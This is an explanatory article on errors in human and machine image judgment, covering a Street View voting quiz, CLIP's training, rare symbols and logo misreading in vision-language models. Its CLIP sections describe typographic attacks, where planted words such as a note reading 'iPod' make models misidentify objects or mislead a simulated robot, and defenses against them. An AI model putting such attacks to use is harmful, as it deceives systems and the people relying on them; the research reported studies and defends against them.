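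As an invented example, suppose 100 pictures show a pickup truck on a suburban street. Biden won 60 of these neighborhoods, but for each picture, 70% of people answer "Trump". Another 100 pictures show apartment blocks. Biden won 80 of those neighborhoods, and 75% of people answer "Biden".

| | Truck pictures | Apartment pictures | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess right | 60% | 80% | 70% |
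| Majority right | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Individuals right | 46% | 65% | 55.5% |
| Noise (points) | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| Bias (points) | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Variance (points) | −6 | 15 | 4.5 |

On the truck pictures, individuals are right 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 60% = 46% of the time. This is better than the majority's 40% because the 30% who disagree with the majority are right more often. Domingos points out that disagreement reduces error in such cases. The 8.0 points in the quiz are therefore the error that disagreement added where the majority was right, minus the error it removed where the majority was wrong.

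A majority vote removes variance but not bias. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) calculates how little extra judgments help when their errors are correlated. An average of k judgments whose errors have a correlation of ρ is worth only k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones, so at a correlation of 0.9, 12 judgments and 1,614 judgments both count as about 1.1.

Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues suggested that the method could also diagnose automated systems. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) applies a related split to AI models and reports variance as a share of total error. The share is 0 for a model that always makes the same mistakes and 1 for one whose mistakes are all inconsistent. In the quiz, variance accounts for 64% of the avoidable error (8.0 of 12.5 points).

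### Pickup trucks and open sky

To find out what misled people, the researchers looked for test images that more than 60% of people had labeled "Trump" but the model had given less than a 20% chance of being Trump neighborhoods. There were 21 such images, and Trump had won the neighborhoods shown in only four. Fifteen of the 21 (71%) contained a pickup truck, compared with 41 of 100 randomly chosen test images. The researchers found no images with the opposite mistake, where the model gave Trump more than an 80% chance but fewer than 40% of people chose him.

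Some readers had told the newspaper that they saw pickups as a clear sign of a conservative area, so trucks are a plausible cause. But all 21 images also had wide stretches of open sky, and pickups may be more common in such places. With so few images, the effect of the truck is hard to separate from that of its surroundings.

The team also searched for misleading features more systematically. They fitted a curve to find what share of people typically answered "Trump" at each estimated probability, then subtracted that share from the actual share for each image. If 50% of people typically answer "Trump" at a given probability but 65% do for one image, the remainder is 15 points. They trained a second network to predict these remainders from the images, and its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the true values.

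The researchers then divided each of the four views into 16 squares, covered one square at a time with gray and recorded how much the second network's prediction changed. The squares that pushed the prediction most towards "Trump" showed open sky and other signs of low population density, such as roads without curbs. Census-style data supported this finding, since people were more likely to answer "Trump" for sparsely populated neighborhoods than for dense ones with the same estimated probability. Despite the paper's title, the evidence about trucks comes from inspecting the 21 images by hand, not from covering squares.

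A simpler approach would have been to train a network to predict the gap between people's answers and the election results, but this can misidentify features that people use correctly as sources of error. Suppose Trump wins 70% of neighborhoods with a car in the picture and 20% of those without. The best strategy is to answer "Trump" whenever there is a car, which is wrong for 30% of the pictures with cars. The network would learn to associate cars with excess "Trump" answers, even though people were already using the cars as well as possible.

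People may also have neglected roads as a clue. A network trained on the election results associated roads with Trump more strongly than one trained to imitate people's answers. Two-lane highways with a double yellow line were the strongest sign, possibly because they indicate a rural area. The researchers are cautious about this finding because it is difficult to compare what influences two different networks.

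None of these tests changed the pictures people saw. A more direct test of the effect of trucks would be to show some people the original street and others the same street with its pickup edited out.

### Why a weak clue can seem strong

Pickup trucks do give some evidence of how a city votes. Gebru, Krause and colleagues (2017), in *Using Deep Learning and Google Street View to Estimate the Demographic Makeup*, identified 22 million vehicles in Street View images of 200 American cities. A city with more pickups than sedans had an 82% chance of voting Republican, and one with more sedans had an 88% chance of voting Democratic. But these figures come from counting vehicles across a whole city, and a single truck in a picture is much weaker evidence.

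Suppose that pickups appeared in 50% of the quiz images from Trump neighborhoods and 34% of those from Biden neighborhoods, which would fit the overall figure of about 41%. A truck would then raise the chance that Trump had won from 45% to:

(0.449 × 0.50) / (0.449 × 0.50 + 0.551 × 0.34) = 55%

Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, offer an explanation of why people give such clues too much weight. In their theory, a trait represents a group if this ratio is high:

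share of the group with the trait / share of a comparison group with the trait

Such traits come to mind first, so people overestimate how common they are. People think of Floridians as elderly because Florida has a larger share of old people than the rest of the country, but only about 17% of its residents are over 65. Someone who believed that pickups appeared in 70% of Trump images and 25% of Biden images would put the chance of a Trump win at 70%, not 55%. Bordalo and colleagues found that people exaggerate the differences between Republicans' and Democrats' political views, but the quiz didn't measure how common readers thought pickups were, so this explanation of their errors is untested.

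The American flag is a clearer example of how a symbol's cultural meaning can differ from its statistical value. Some readers took flags as a sign of Trump support, but neighborhoods with prominent flags were evenly split. Trump won about 45% of all the neighborhoods, so a flag was only slight evidence that he had won a particular one. Even a symbol that reveals its owner's politics may be weak evidence about a precinct, which has about 1,000 people on average.

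Training on election results can correct a stereotype because every truck in a Biden neighborhood lowers the weight the network gives trucks. If pickups were as common in the 52,025 training locations as in the quiz, about 21,000 locations had one, which is enough to estimate how well a truck predicts the vote. The party classifier had only 136 accounts to learn from about the Habitat for Humanity logo.

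The labels also have to be independent of the stereotype. When Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues trained a network on people's answers, it matched the majority answer on 88.0% of the test images and presumably learned many of the same mistakes. Medical researchers have the same reason to check doctors' judgments against patients' outcomes. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2022) reports suggestive evidence that doctors give too much weight to symptoms representative of a heart attack, such as chest pain.

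### An imperfect yardstick

The method's weak point is that the model may be less accurate than the best possible classifier. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) notes that the best possible classifier is typically unavailable in practice, so researchers often cannot estimate noise or bias directly. If that classifier could get 80% of the quiz images right, the bias would be 9.3 points instead of 4.5, and the noise 20.0 instead of 24.8. The variance would remain 8.0, since its calculation doesn't involve the model.

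Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues reply that a weaker model can only make the bias look smaller, so their figure is a lower bound. They also argue that an imperfect model is still useful if it detects something that people miss. The gap between the model and the majority is too large to be chance. The model got about 496 test images wrong and the majority 586, so they disagreed on at most 1,082. With a net difference of 90 images, McNemar's test statistic is at least 90² / 1,082 = 7.5, well above the threshold for significance.

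The researchers report that the network's accuracy leveled off before it had used all the training images, and they offer this as further evidence that the model was close to the best possible. The leveling off suggests that more photographs would not have helped that kind of network much, but a different kind might still do better. For instance, a ResNet pretrained on ImageNet reads text poorly, so it could miss a candidate's name on a yard sign. The model would recover some of that information from the answers of readers who noticed the sign.

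The lower-bound argument applies to the amount of bias, not its causes. If the model gave too little weight to open sky, people who weighted it correctly would appear to overuse it. The researchers could check this by comparing dense and sparse neighborhoods with the same estimated probability. If Trump had won more of the sparse ones, people would have been at least partly right to rely on density. The probabilities matched the election results overall, but the published check didn't separate dense neighborhoods from sparse ones.

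The readers also chose to take a *New York Times* quiz, so other Americans might rely on different stereotypes or hold the same ones more or less strongly.

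## CLIP: a model that reads print and can be misled by it

Training on ImageNet's category labels does little to teach a network to read. OpenAI's CLIP learned from captions instead, which often repeat the words in a picture. This made CLIP better at using print, but a note with the wrong word on it can make the model misidentify the object beside the note.

### Matching images with captions

CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns a caption into a vector with equally many numbers. CLIP scales both vectors to length 1, multiplies their corresponding numbers and adds up the products. The sum is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated.

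Training raises the similarity between each picture and its own caption and lowers it for mismatched pairs. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so every picture had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones. For a batch of N pairs, the contrastive loss is:

loss = −(1/2N) × Σᵢ [ log( exp(t·sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(t·sᵢⱼ) ) + log( exp(t·sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(t·sⱼᵢ) ) ]

Here sᵢⱼ is the similarity between picture i and caption j. The multiplier t starts at about 14, and training can raise it to at most 100. Each logarithm contains a softmax, as in an ordinary classifier. The first softmax is the probability the model assigns to picture i's own caption among all the captions in the batch, and the second is the probability it assigns to caption i's own picture among all the pictures.

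Suppose a batch has only three pictures: a dog and two plain blue book covers, titled *Roses* and *Bread*. The image encoder can distinguish a book from a dog but cannot read, so it gives the two covers the same list of numbers. The similarities might be:

| | "Our dog" | "Roses, paperback" | "Bread, paperback" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Cover of *Roses* | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cover of *Bread* | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

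With t = 10, the probabilities of the right captions for the dog and for *Roses* are:

dog: exp(5) / [exp(5) + exp(1) + exp(1)] = 0.96, so the loss is 0.04

*Roses*: exp(4) / [exp(1) + exp(4) + exp(4)] = 0.49, so the loss is 0.72

*Bread* has the same loss as *Roses*. The columns contain the same numbers as the rows, so the loss for the whole batch is (0.04 + 0.72 + 0.72) / 3 = 0.49.

Getting better at recognizing books would hardly help the encoder, because it would still split the probability for each cover evenly between the two captions. It can tell the covers apart only by their printed titles. If it learns enough about letters to give each cover a similarity of 0.6 with its own title and 0.2 with the other, the right caption's probability rises to 0.98 and the batch's loss falls to 0.03. In ImageNet, both covers would have the same label, "book jacket".

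Category labels can teach a classifier a few words that recur with one label, as "pharmacy" did on storefronts, but captions cover far more words. To collect their 400 million image-caption pairs, Radford and colleagues searched for 500,000 words and phrases, including every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, as well as the titles of its more popular articles. They kept up to 20,000 pairs for each word or phrase to prevent the most common subjects from dominating the dataset.

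### How often captions repeat the print

In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) measured how often captions repeat text shown in their images. They studied LAION-2B, a public collection that other researchers have used to train their own versions of CLIP. They ran OCR on almost 2 billion images and found text in 55% of them. In 33% of all the images, at least one caption word also appeared in the image. About 30% of all caption words appeared in their images, counting near matches to allow for OCR mistakes.

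These figures probably overstate how common repetition is on the web. LAION-2B excludes pairs that OpenAI's CLIP scored as having low similarity, and CLIP gives higher scores to captions that repeat the text in the image. Repetition is still common without this filter. In CC12M, which was assembled without CLIP, Lin and colleagues found text in 37% of the images and near matches in that text for 17% of the caption words.

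To find out how captions that repeat the text in a picture affect learning, the team trained small CLIP models on sets of three million image-caption pairs from LAION-2B. They tested each model on ImageNet's categories without training it on ImageNet. A 50-layer ResNet trained on random pairs got 20.4% right. Accuracy was almost the same, at 19.3%, when every training picture contained text but no caption repeated it. It dropped to 1.2% when every word of every caption also appeared in the picture. A model can match such captions to their pictures by spelling, so it can do well in training without learning what a dog or a chair looks like.

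The team also trained BLIP, a related model that can answer questions about pictures. On questions that required reading, BLIP scored 14.0% after training on captions that never repeated the text in the picture, and 19.6% after training on captions that were each at least half repeated text. Its score on questions about ordinary photographs fell from 71.1% to 67.0%. Both sets of training pictures contained text, so the improvement in reading came from the captions.

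### Classifying with written labels

To use CLIP as a classifier, a user writes each label as a short caption, such as "A photo of a dog". The text encoder turns each caption into a list of numbers, and CLIP chooses the label whose list is most similar to the picture's. These lists serve as the final weights, which the party classifier had to learn from labeled photographs. On ImageNet, CLIP got 76.2% right this way, matching a ResNet-50 trained on all 1.28 million of the labeled images.

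The wording of the labels affects the result. "Boxer" can mean a dog or an athlete, and Radford and colleagues got better results on a collection of pet photos when they added "a type of pet" to the labels. Putting quotation marks around the candidate answers helped when the task was to recognize text or numbers in a picture.

A small difference in similarity can produce a very confident answer. If t has reached its maximum of 100, a label whose similarity is 0.03 higher than another's is about 20 times as likely, since exp(100 × 0.03) ≈ 20.

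### The apple labeled "iPod"

A model can compare pictures with words directly only if its image encoder gives a thing and its written name similar numbers. Researchers at OpenAI found this in single neurons, the individual values that the network computes on the way to its output. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) describes one neuron that responded both to pictures of Spider-Man and to the word "spider".

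Such neurons also make typographic attacks possible, in which a word placed in a scene leads a model to name the word instead of the object. The Decoder reported OpenAI's best-known example, in which CLIP classified an apple as an iPod because of a handwritten note with the word "iPod" on it. Text can also mislead CLIP without naming the wrong answer. Dollar signs over a picture of a poodle activated a neuron associated with finance, and CLIP classified the dog as a piggy bank.

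In an example from Goh and colleagues, a picture of a meerkat with "iPod" written over it got a score of 95.5% for "iPod" and 0.2% for "meerkat". If t was 100, this enormous gap corresponds to a difference in similarity of only about 0.06:

ln(95.5 / 0.2) / 100 = 0.06

CLIP may therefore have detected most of what makes a meerkat recognizable and still given that label almost no probability. The list of labels also makes the mistake look worse, because the classifier had to choose between "apple" and "iPod" when "an apple with a note saying iPod" would have described the first picture fully. The attack measures how much weight a model gives to a word compared with an object, and that weight is often reasonable because a picture on the web with "iPod" written on it usually does have something to do with iPods.

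In *Disentangling Visual and Written Concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) tried to separate written from visual information in CLIP's output. They trained a projection, which multiplies the output by a grid of numbers and can keep some directions while discarding others. The results showed that written and visual content can be at least partly separated in the finished output, but the study did not locate the parts of the network that put the written content there. Their 180 test photographs of objects with written notes became a standard test for later methods.

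### Twenty-six percentage points

Small collections like that one can't show much about how models differ. In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) took 1,162 pictures of 660 kinds of object beside sticky notes with unrelated words on them. They made a second version of each picture with the writing covered in the color of the note. The model chose between two answers, the object and the written word. Because the two versions differ only in the writing, any drop in accuracy when the writing is visible measures its effect.

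Across 99 models that match images with text, accuracy dropped by an average of 26 percentage points. Westerhoff and colleagues calculated this by subtracting one accuracy from the other, though some later papers write it as "26%". The average includes 13 models trained so little that they got only 73% to 91% right even without the writing. Adding the words changed their accuracy by less than two points, presumably because they had barely learned to read. Without those 13, the average drop is about 30 points.

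| Model | Writing covered | Writing visible | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, OpenAI's best 2021 version | 99.2% | 33.9% | 65.4 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% | 39.1 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% | 14.1 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 97.4% | 81.7% | 15.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% | 11.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 8.2 |
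| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 2.7 |

OpenAI's CLIP scored well below the 50% expected from guessing because it chose the written word for two pictures out of three.

The models below it in the table are vision-language models, which pass the output of an image encoder to a language model. LLaVA uses OpenAI's CLIP as its encoder, and the writing misled the version with the larger language model much less. Adding a warning about typographic attacks to the prompt made little difference. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 date from 2024 and 2025, so these results may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

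The training data mattered a great deal. Westerhoff and colleagues compared ten models with the same design, and their accuracy with the writing visible ranged from 68% to 92%. A model trained on an unfiltered pool of web images got 88.7% right, while one trained on only the part of that pool that OpenAI's CLIP scored highly got 71.2%. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that CLIP gives higher scores to captions that repeat the print, since filtering by those scores would leave a larger share of such captions in the next model's training data.

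The two papers seem to disagree about which models are most sensitive to text. Lin and colleagues found that a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B matched pictures of single words to those words more strongly than OpenAI's model of the same size did. But in the sticky-note test, the LAION model got 74.7% right and OpenAI's got 60.8%. The difference may come from the tests, because a picture of a word on a blank background contains no competing object. If so, how well a model reads is a poor guide to how much a word will influence it when an object is also present.

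### A robot that fetches the wrong object

A robot may act on a wrong label. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) studied a simulated household robot that had to find a requested object, pick it up and carry it somewhere else. When the object's name was printed elsewhere in the scene, it misled the robot in 40 of 59 trials (67.8%). In some of these, the robot picked up and delivered the wrong object.

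The robot stored each label in a map of its surroundings, so a wrong label could still guide its movements after the text was out of view. A classifier, by contrast, processes each photograph separately.

Iranmanesh and Liu selected the 59 trials from a set of 1,199. They kept only those in which they could attribute a failure to the text, because the robot usually failed at the task anyway. They had also added CLIP to the system. The robot's original object detector did not compare images with text in this way, so they expected printed words to have no effect on it. The experiment shows what could happen in a robot that lets CLIP overrule its detector, but not how often household robots make this mistake.

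### The attention heads that carry text

Most versions of CLIP process images with a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into small squares called patches and computes a list of numbers for each. Another list, the class token, gathers information about the whole picture and becomes the output that CLIP compares with captions. It gathers this information through attention heads, each of which gives every patch a weight and adds a weighted sum of information from the patches to the class token. A typical model has 12 to 16 heads in each layer.

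Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked for the heads that carry text. They first trained simple classifiers to identify an added word from the class token after each layer. These did badly in the early layers and improved abruptly in the second half of the network, reaching more than 99% accuracy at the end. Information about the object built up gradually instead. The abrupt improvement suggested that a few heads were responsible, and the team searched for them as follows:

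1. They added a strip of text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention went to the strip.
2. Starting with the head that attended to it most, they switched heads off by setting their contribution to the class token to zero.
3. They left a head off only if this improved accuracy on pictures with a false word added.
4. They stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures had fallen by a full percentage point, or after ten heads in a row had brought no improvement.

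At most a tenth of the heads mattered. The table gives the results for five sizes of CLIP trained on LAION-2B. The middle columns show accuracy on pictures from 100 ImageNet categories with a false word added to each picture, and the last column shows accuracy at choosing the word shown in a picture from a short list.

| Size | Heads off | False word: original model | False word: heads off | False word: text blurred | Word recognition, before and after |
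|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 8 of 144 | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% | 55.5% → 25.0% |
| L | 29 of 288 | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% | 65.8% → 35.5% |
| H | 24 of 384 | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% | 63.5% → 51.3% |
| G | 29 of 480 | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% | 65.1% → 51.4% |
| bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% | 74.8% → 54.5% |

Switching off the heads raised accuracy by 17 to 22 points when a false word was present and lowered word recognition by 12 to 31 points. The models could still read some text, so other heads must process text too.

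Blurring the text was a simpler defense and worked better on this test. OCR software found the text in each picture, and a program blurred it before CLIP received the image. Hufe and colleagues point out that this takes extra computation for every picture, while switching off heads is a one-time change. Their method also provides evidence about how the model works, because when they changed the heads' attention gradually instead of switching it off, the false word's influence rose and fell with it.

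The method also helped with a version of CLIP built to classify skin lesions. Written labels cut its accuracy on one collection of melanoma images from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off the text-carrying heads raised it to 81.4%.

### Finding the heads without labels

Hufe and colleagues needed labeled pictures to decide which heads to switch off. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) present a method that doesn't need labels in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*. They break each head's output into many features and collect the pictures that activate each feature most strongly. If a feature detects cats, CLIP gives these pictures similar outputs because they all show cats. If a feature detects print, the pictures show product labels, book covers and watermarks, which have little else in common, so CLIP's outputs for them differ more. Heads whose features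 have such mixed collections are probably the ones that carry information about text.

Switching off the heads chosen this way raised average accuracy across five sizes of CLIP from 45.6% to 82.4% on Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs. When Liu and colleagues ran Dyslexify on the same photographs, it reached 63.7%. The new method lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by an average of 1.0 point, and by 3.3 points for the largest model.

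To reduce that loss, the team tried switching off a head only when its output was unusually strong compared with its output on pictures without text. The average loss fell to 0.2 points, and accuracy on the photographs with notes was still 76.8%.

The heads may respond more to the look of print than to words. Liu and colleagues used a second method to rank the heads, measuring how much their features depend on added text. In the smallest model, scrambled letter shapes gave nearly the same ranking as real words, with a correlation of 0.98. In a larger model, the correlation was 0.79.

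The approach helped vision-language models much less. It improved Gemma 3's answers by about one percentage point, and switching off randomly chosen heads worked about as well except on the hardest questions. Qwen3-VL also improved slightly, but InternVL3.5 did not. These models pass information about all the patches to the language model, so text may reach it by other routes.

### What a model loses when it stops reading

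None of these defenses checks whether a word correctly describes the object it appears on. The version that switches off heads only when they respond strongly would also switch them off for "pharmacy" on a pharmacy, where the word is the best clue. Liu and colleagues did not measure how much reading ability their method removes.

Hufe and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of when suppressing text is worthwhile. Suppose that every picture in a collection contains a word and that a share f of the words are false. If suppression gains g points on pictures with false words and loses r points on the others, it breaks even when:

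f × g = (1 − f) × r, or f = r / (g + r)

For the smallest model, g is 19.9 and r is 30.5, so f is 61%. The five models range from 37% to 61%. The estimate is probably too high for most uses, because the word-recognition test shows no object that the model could use instead of the word, whereas a pharmacy may also have a green cross. Even so, false labels would have to be fairly common in a collection of ordinary street photographs before suppression helped. The calculation changes when one kind of mistake is much more harmful than the other, as in diagnosing melanoma, or when someone deliberately adds false words.

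A model can resist false labels and still read. In the tests by Westerhoff and colleagues, vision-language models with larger language models were generally less affected by the sticky notes and also did better on reading tests. GPT-4o lost only 2.7 points with no part of it switched off. A language model can treat the object and the writing as separate facts and use the question to select which one to report, whereas CLIP has to combine them into a single list of numbers before it compares the picture with any label.

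## Logos and rare symbols shown to vision-language models

A caption can name a charity, so a model could learn more about the Habitat for Humanity logo from one captioned photograph of it than from one with a party label. But the model still needs enough captioned photographs, and most symbols are rare on the web too.

A vision-language model can get a symbol wrong in three ways. It may never have learned what the symbol means. It may have been trained on the symbol so often that it misses a change to it. Or it may recognize the symbol but assign it a meaning that doesn't fit the setting. More training examples would help with an unknown symbol, but could make a model even more likely to miss a change in a familiar one.

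### How accuracy depends on the number of captions

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, examined how a model's accuracy on a concept depends on how often the concept appears in its training data. They took 4,029 concepts, mostly names of things, from 27 test collections and counted them as follows:

1. They indexed the words in the training captions and looked up each concept. For a concept of several words, they took the captions that contained all of them.
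2. They ran an image-tagging program on the training pictures to find out which concepts each one showed.
3. They counted only the pairs in which the concept appeared in both the caption and the picture.

The last step is important because captions often leave out what a picture shows. In 5% to 36% of the pairs, depending on the dataset, the picture and caption had no concept in common. A snapshot of Habitat volunteers captioned "Great day with the team!" would not count as an example of the charity, and a model could not learn the charity's name from it.

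Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(number of matching pairs)

The slope b differs between models and tests. As an illustration, suppose it is 10 percentage points and a model correctly classifies 30% of the pictures of a concept that appears in 100 pairs:

| Matching pairs | Accuracy | Extra pairs needed for the last 10 points |
|---|---|---|
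| 100 | 30% | |
| 1,000 | 40% | 900 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 9,000 |
| 100,000 | 60% | 90,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 70% | 900,000 |

Doubling the whole dataset would double every count, but it would add only 10 × log₁₀(2) = 3 points.

The trend appeared in CLIP models trained on four datasets of 3 million to 400 million image-text pairs. Frequency might still not be the cause, since common concepts may have more training pictures that closely resemble the test pictures, or may be easier to recognize. To test the first explanation, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million pictures most similar to the test pictures from a dataset of 200 million and trained on the rest. Accuracy fell, but the trend remained. It also appeared in models trained on 30 million artificial pictures whose mix of concepts differed from the web's, which makes it less likely that the trend exists only because rare concepts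 are harder to recognize.

The published trend lines average many concepts of similar frequency, so an individual symbol could be well above or below the line. A bold logo that always looks the same is probably easier to learn than a species of snake.

More than two-thirds of the concepts had almost negligible counts relative to the size of the datasets. Combining web datasets would do little to fill these gaps, because mostly the same concepts are rare in all of them. The correlations between the datasets' counts were 0.63 to 0.97. The captions in one dataset, CC-3M, contain no proper nouns, so a model trained only on it could not learn the name "Habitat for Humanity", however many pictures showed the logo.

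Udandarao and colleagues also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the wormsnake. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet. Among the larger models, each extra point on ImageNet was associated with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts, so the gap was smaller for models that did better on ImageNet.

### Rare emotions mistaken for common ones

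*Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues, 2026) found a related effect with facial expressions. The researchers gave vision-language models 495 video clips, 45 for each of 11 emotions. These models' training data is mostly secret, so the researchers used the frequency of each emotion word in Google Books to estimate how often captions mention that emotion.

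The frequency of an emotion's name in English had a correlation of 0.79 with Gemini 2.5 Flash's F1 scores and 0.80 with Qwen2.5-VL's. The F1 score combines the share of an emotion's clips that a model finds with how often the model is right when it names that emotion. Gemini scored 0.60 for happiness, 0.26 for disappointment and 0.09 for helplessness.

The 0.79 correlation is based on only eleven emotions, so by a standard calculation the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.37 to 0.94. Rare emotions may also be harder to see. Helplessness, for example, has no sign as clear as a smile. Agarwal and colleagues reply that the models often mistook disappointment for sadness but hardly ever the reverse, whereas faces that merely looked alike should cause mistakes in both directions.

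Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL on a set with equal numbers of clips for each emotion improved its results on the rare ones. The model could therefore learn them, but extra training might have helped with any difficult category, whether or not rarity had made it difficult. Two specialist video networks that had not learned from captions had similar trouble. One scored 0.70 for happiness and 0.18 for contempt. It had trained on an unbalanced set of clips, so rarity could be the cause there too, but the result also fits the simpler explanation that contempt is hard to see.

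### Knowing the picture and the word separately

A vision-language model may be unable to name a symbol even if its image encoder can recognize it and its language model can describe it in detail. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) deliberately created this situation in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*. They built a version of LLaVA from a language model and an image encoder trained only to classify ImageNet photographs. An adapter between the two converts the encoder's output into vectors that the language model can process like words. The adapter learns to do this from pictures paired with text, so the researchers removed the pairs that involved a few everyday objects, such as pizzas, umbrellas and toothbrushes, then tested the finished model on pictures of those objects.

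A model trained without examples of the objects named them in 21.5% of the pictures, compared with 87.3% for a model trained on all the pairs. It mistook an umbrella for a kite. It also described a pizza as a "large, round pie with a crust", which counted as a failure because it lacked the word "pizza", so the score understates what the model detected. The test used the same objects for both models, so the objects' difficulty can't explain the gap. This is more direct evidence than the correlations that examples matter, although it compares many examples with none.

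Gideoni and colleagues found that pictures and words are arranged differently. If the arrangements had matched, pizza pictures would have lain near pictures of pies just as "pizza" lies near "pie", and the adapter could have inferred the missing words. In one example, two images of city scenes had a cosine similarity of 0.96, but their captions, one about red double-decker buses and the other about an old building with a spire, had a similarity of 0.44. They argue that larger models won't remove the mismatch, because pictures and captions contain different information. That may be true of an object with no paired examples, but Udandarao and colleagues' results suggest that better models perform better when examples are merely rare.

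A vision-language model could fail to recognize Habitat for Humanity's emblem on a shirt even if its language model has trained on many articles about the charity. It can use that knowledge only if something links the emblem to the name, either legible lettering on the shirt or training examples that pair the two.

### Shapes that have no name

Models also have trouble with nameless shapes in tasks that don't require naming them. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed models a marked shape in one picture and asked which of four shapes in a second picture matched it. Some trials used common shapes such as stars and circles, and others used random squiggles. An 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL matched 99.7% of the common shapes but only 57.1% of the squiggles, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

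Squiggles look more alike than a star and a circle do, which could explain some of the gap. To find out how much, the researchers compared the vectors the model had computed for the shapes instead of its answers. Choosing the most similar vector gave the right match for 86.1% of the squiggles, so the model had much of the information it needed but didn't use it. Asking it to think step by step lowered its accuracy on squiggles to 37.7%. Shahgir and colleagues attribute this to the model inventing descriptions of the squiggles that then misled it.

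A smaller Qwen3-VL then learned an arbitrary name for each squiggle through exercises that never involved matching shapes across two pictures. Its accuracy on the matching task rose from 29.0% to 62.8% with random strings of characters as names, 70.2% with people's names and 86.0% with names of ordinary objects. With Gemma 3, random strings worked best, raising accuracy from 30.5% to 65.1%.

Training on the matching task itself is an alternative to names. After training on 1,000 pairs of pictures, the same small Qwen model matched 98.7% of new squiggles. It also got 99.4% right on one set of simple mazes, a kind of shape it had not been trained on. The shape tests covered only open models with up to 12 billion parameters, and larger ones may compare unfamiliar shapes better. Models like those tested can't name a little-known logo and may also fail to notice that two people are wearing it.

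### Brand names on logos without words

Models may report a written name in a famous logo that contains no text. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Map Logos to Text via Semantic Entanglement*, tested whether models could detect when a logo had no text. OpenAI's o3 reported nonexistent words for 52.7% of the wordless logos, Gemini 2.5 Pro for 54.3%, Qwen3-VL for 55.6% and LLaVA-1.6 for 66.1%. Shown McDonald's golden arches without letters, models answered "McDonald's" and often described the word as visible. All four correctly read at least 99.5% of the logos made up entirely of text, so poor reading did not cause these errors.

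The models did recognize these symbols. "McDonald's" was wrong only as a transcription, and would have been correct if the question had asked which company the arches represent. The same tendency would help someone identify a charity from its emblem, but would be harmful when checking whether a label actually includes a brand's name.

Telling the models to extract only visible text did not solve the problem. Li and colleagues say that limiting the output to words found by OCR software also failed. This is puzzling because the limit should have excluded any brand name the software hadn't found.

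A change inside LLaVA worked better. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict from the adapter's output whether the model would invent text, then zeroed the 32 positions in each vector that were most useful for the prediction. This reduced the rate of invented text by 29.6 percentage points and accuracy on logos with real text by 3.2. Zeroing 32 random positions changed each figure by less than one point. Recognizing a brand and reading its name therefore seem to be partly separable in LLaVA, as written and visual content are in CLIP.

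Li and colleagues also suggest that circular logos cause the most invented text because so many famous car badges are round. This is less certain, since circular and irregular logos differed by about 4 points for o3. The team tested 50 to 200 logos per condition, and even with 200, each rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

### A fourth stripe on the Adidas logo

Training on a logo can also cause a model to miss changes to it. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used image generators to alter the logos of three car brands and two shoe brands, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They then asked five models to count the stripes, circles or other parts. The six other tasks included counting with images of animals with an extra leg, flags with a missing star or stripe, and chessboards with an extra row.

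The models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, they usually gave the number that would have been right for the original:

| Model | Altered logos right | All seven tasks right | Familiar answer given, all tasks | All tasks right, background removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0% | 16.0% | 76.8% | 40.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.7% | 16.6% | 76.6% | 42.5% |
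| GPT-4.1 | 9.1% | 13.9% | 76.6% | 39.7% |
| o3 | 7.6% | 18.5% | 74.8% | 35.3% |
| o4-mini | 9.3% | 20.3% | 73.7% | 32.5% |
| Average | 6.1% | 17.1% | 75.7% | 38.1% |

The logo test's 207 images are only 69 different pictures, each shown at three sizes. Average accuracy was 0.4% for the car logos and 17.6% for the shoe logos, which implies that only about 23 of the pictures showed shoes. Vo and colleagues think the car logos may have been harder because they take up less of the picture.

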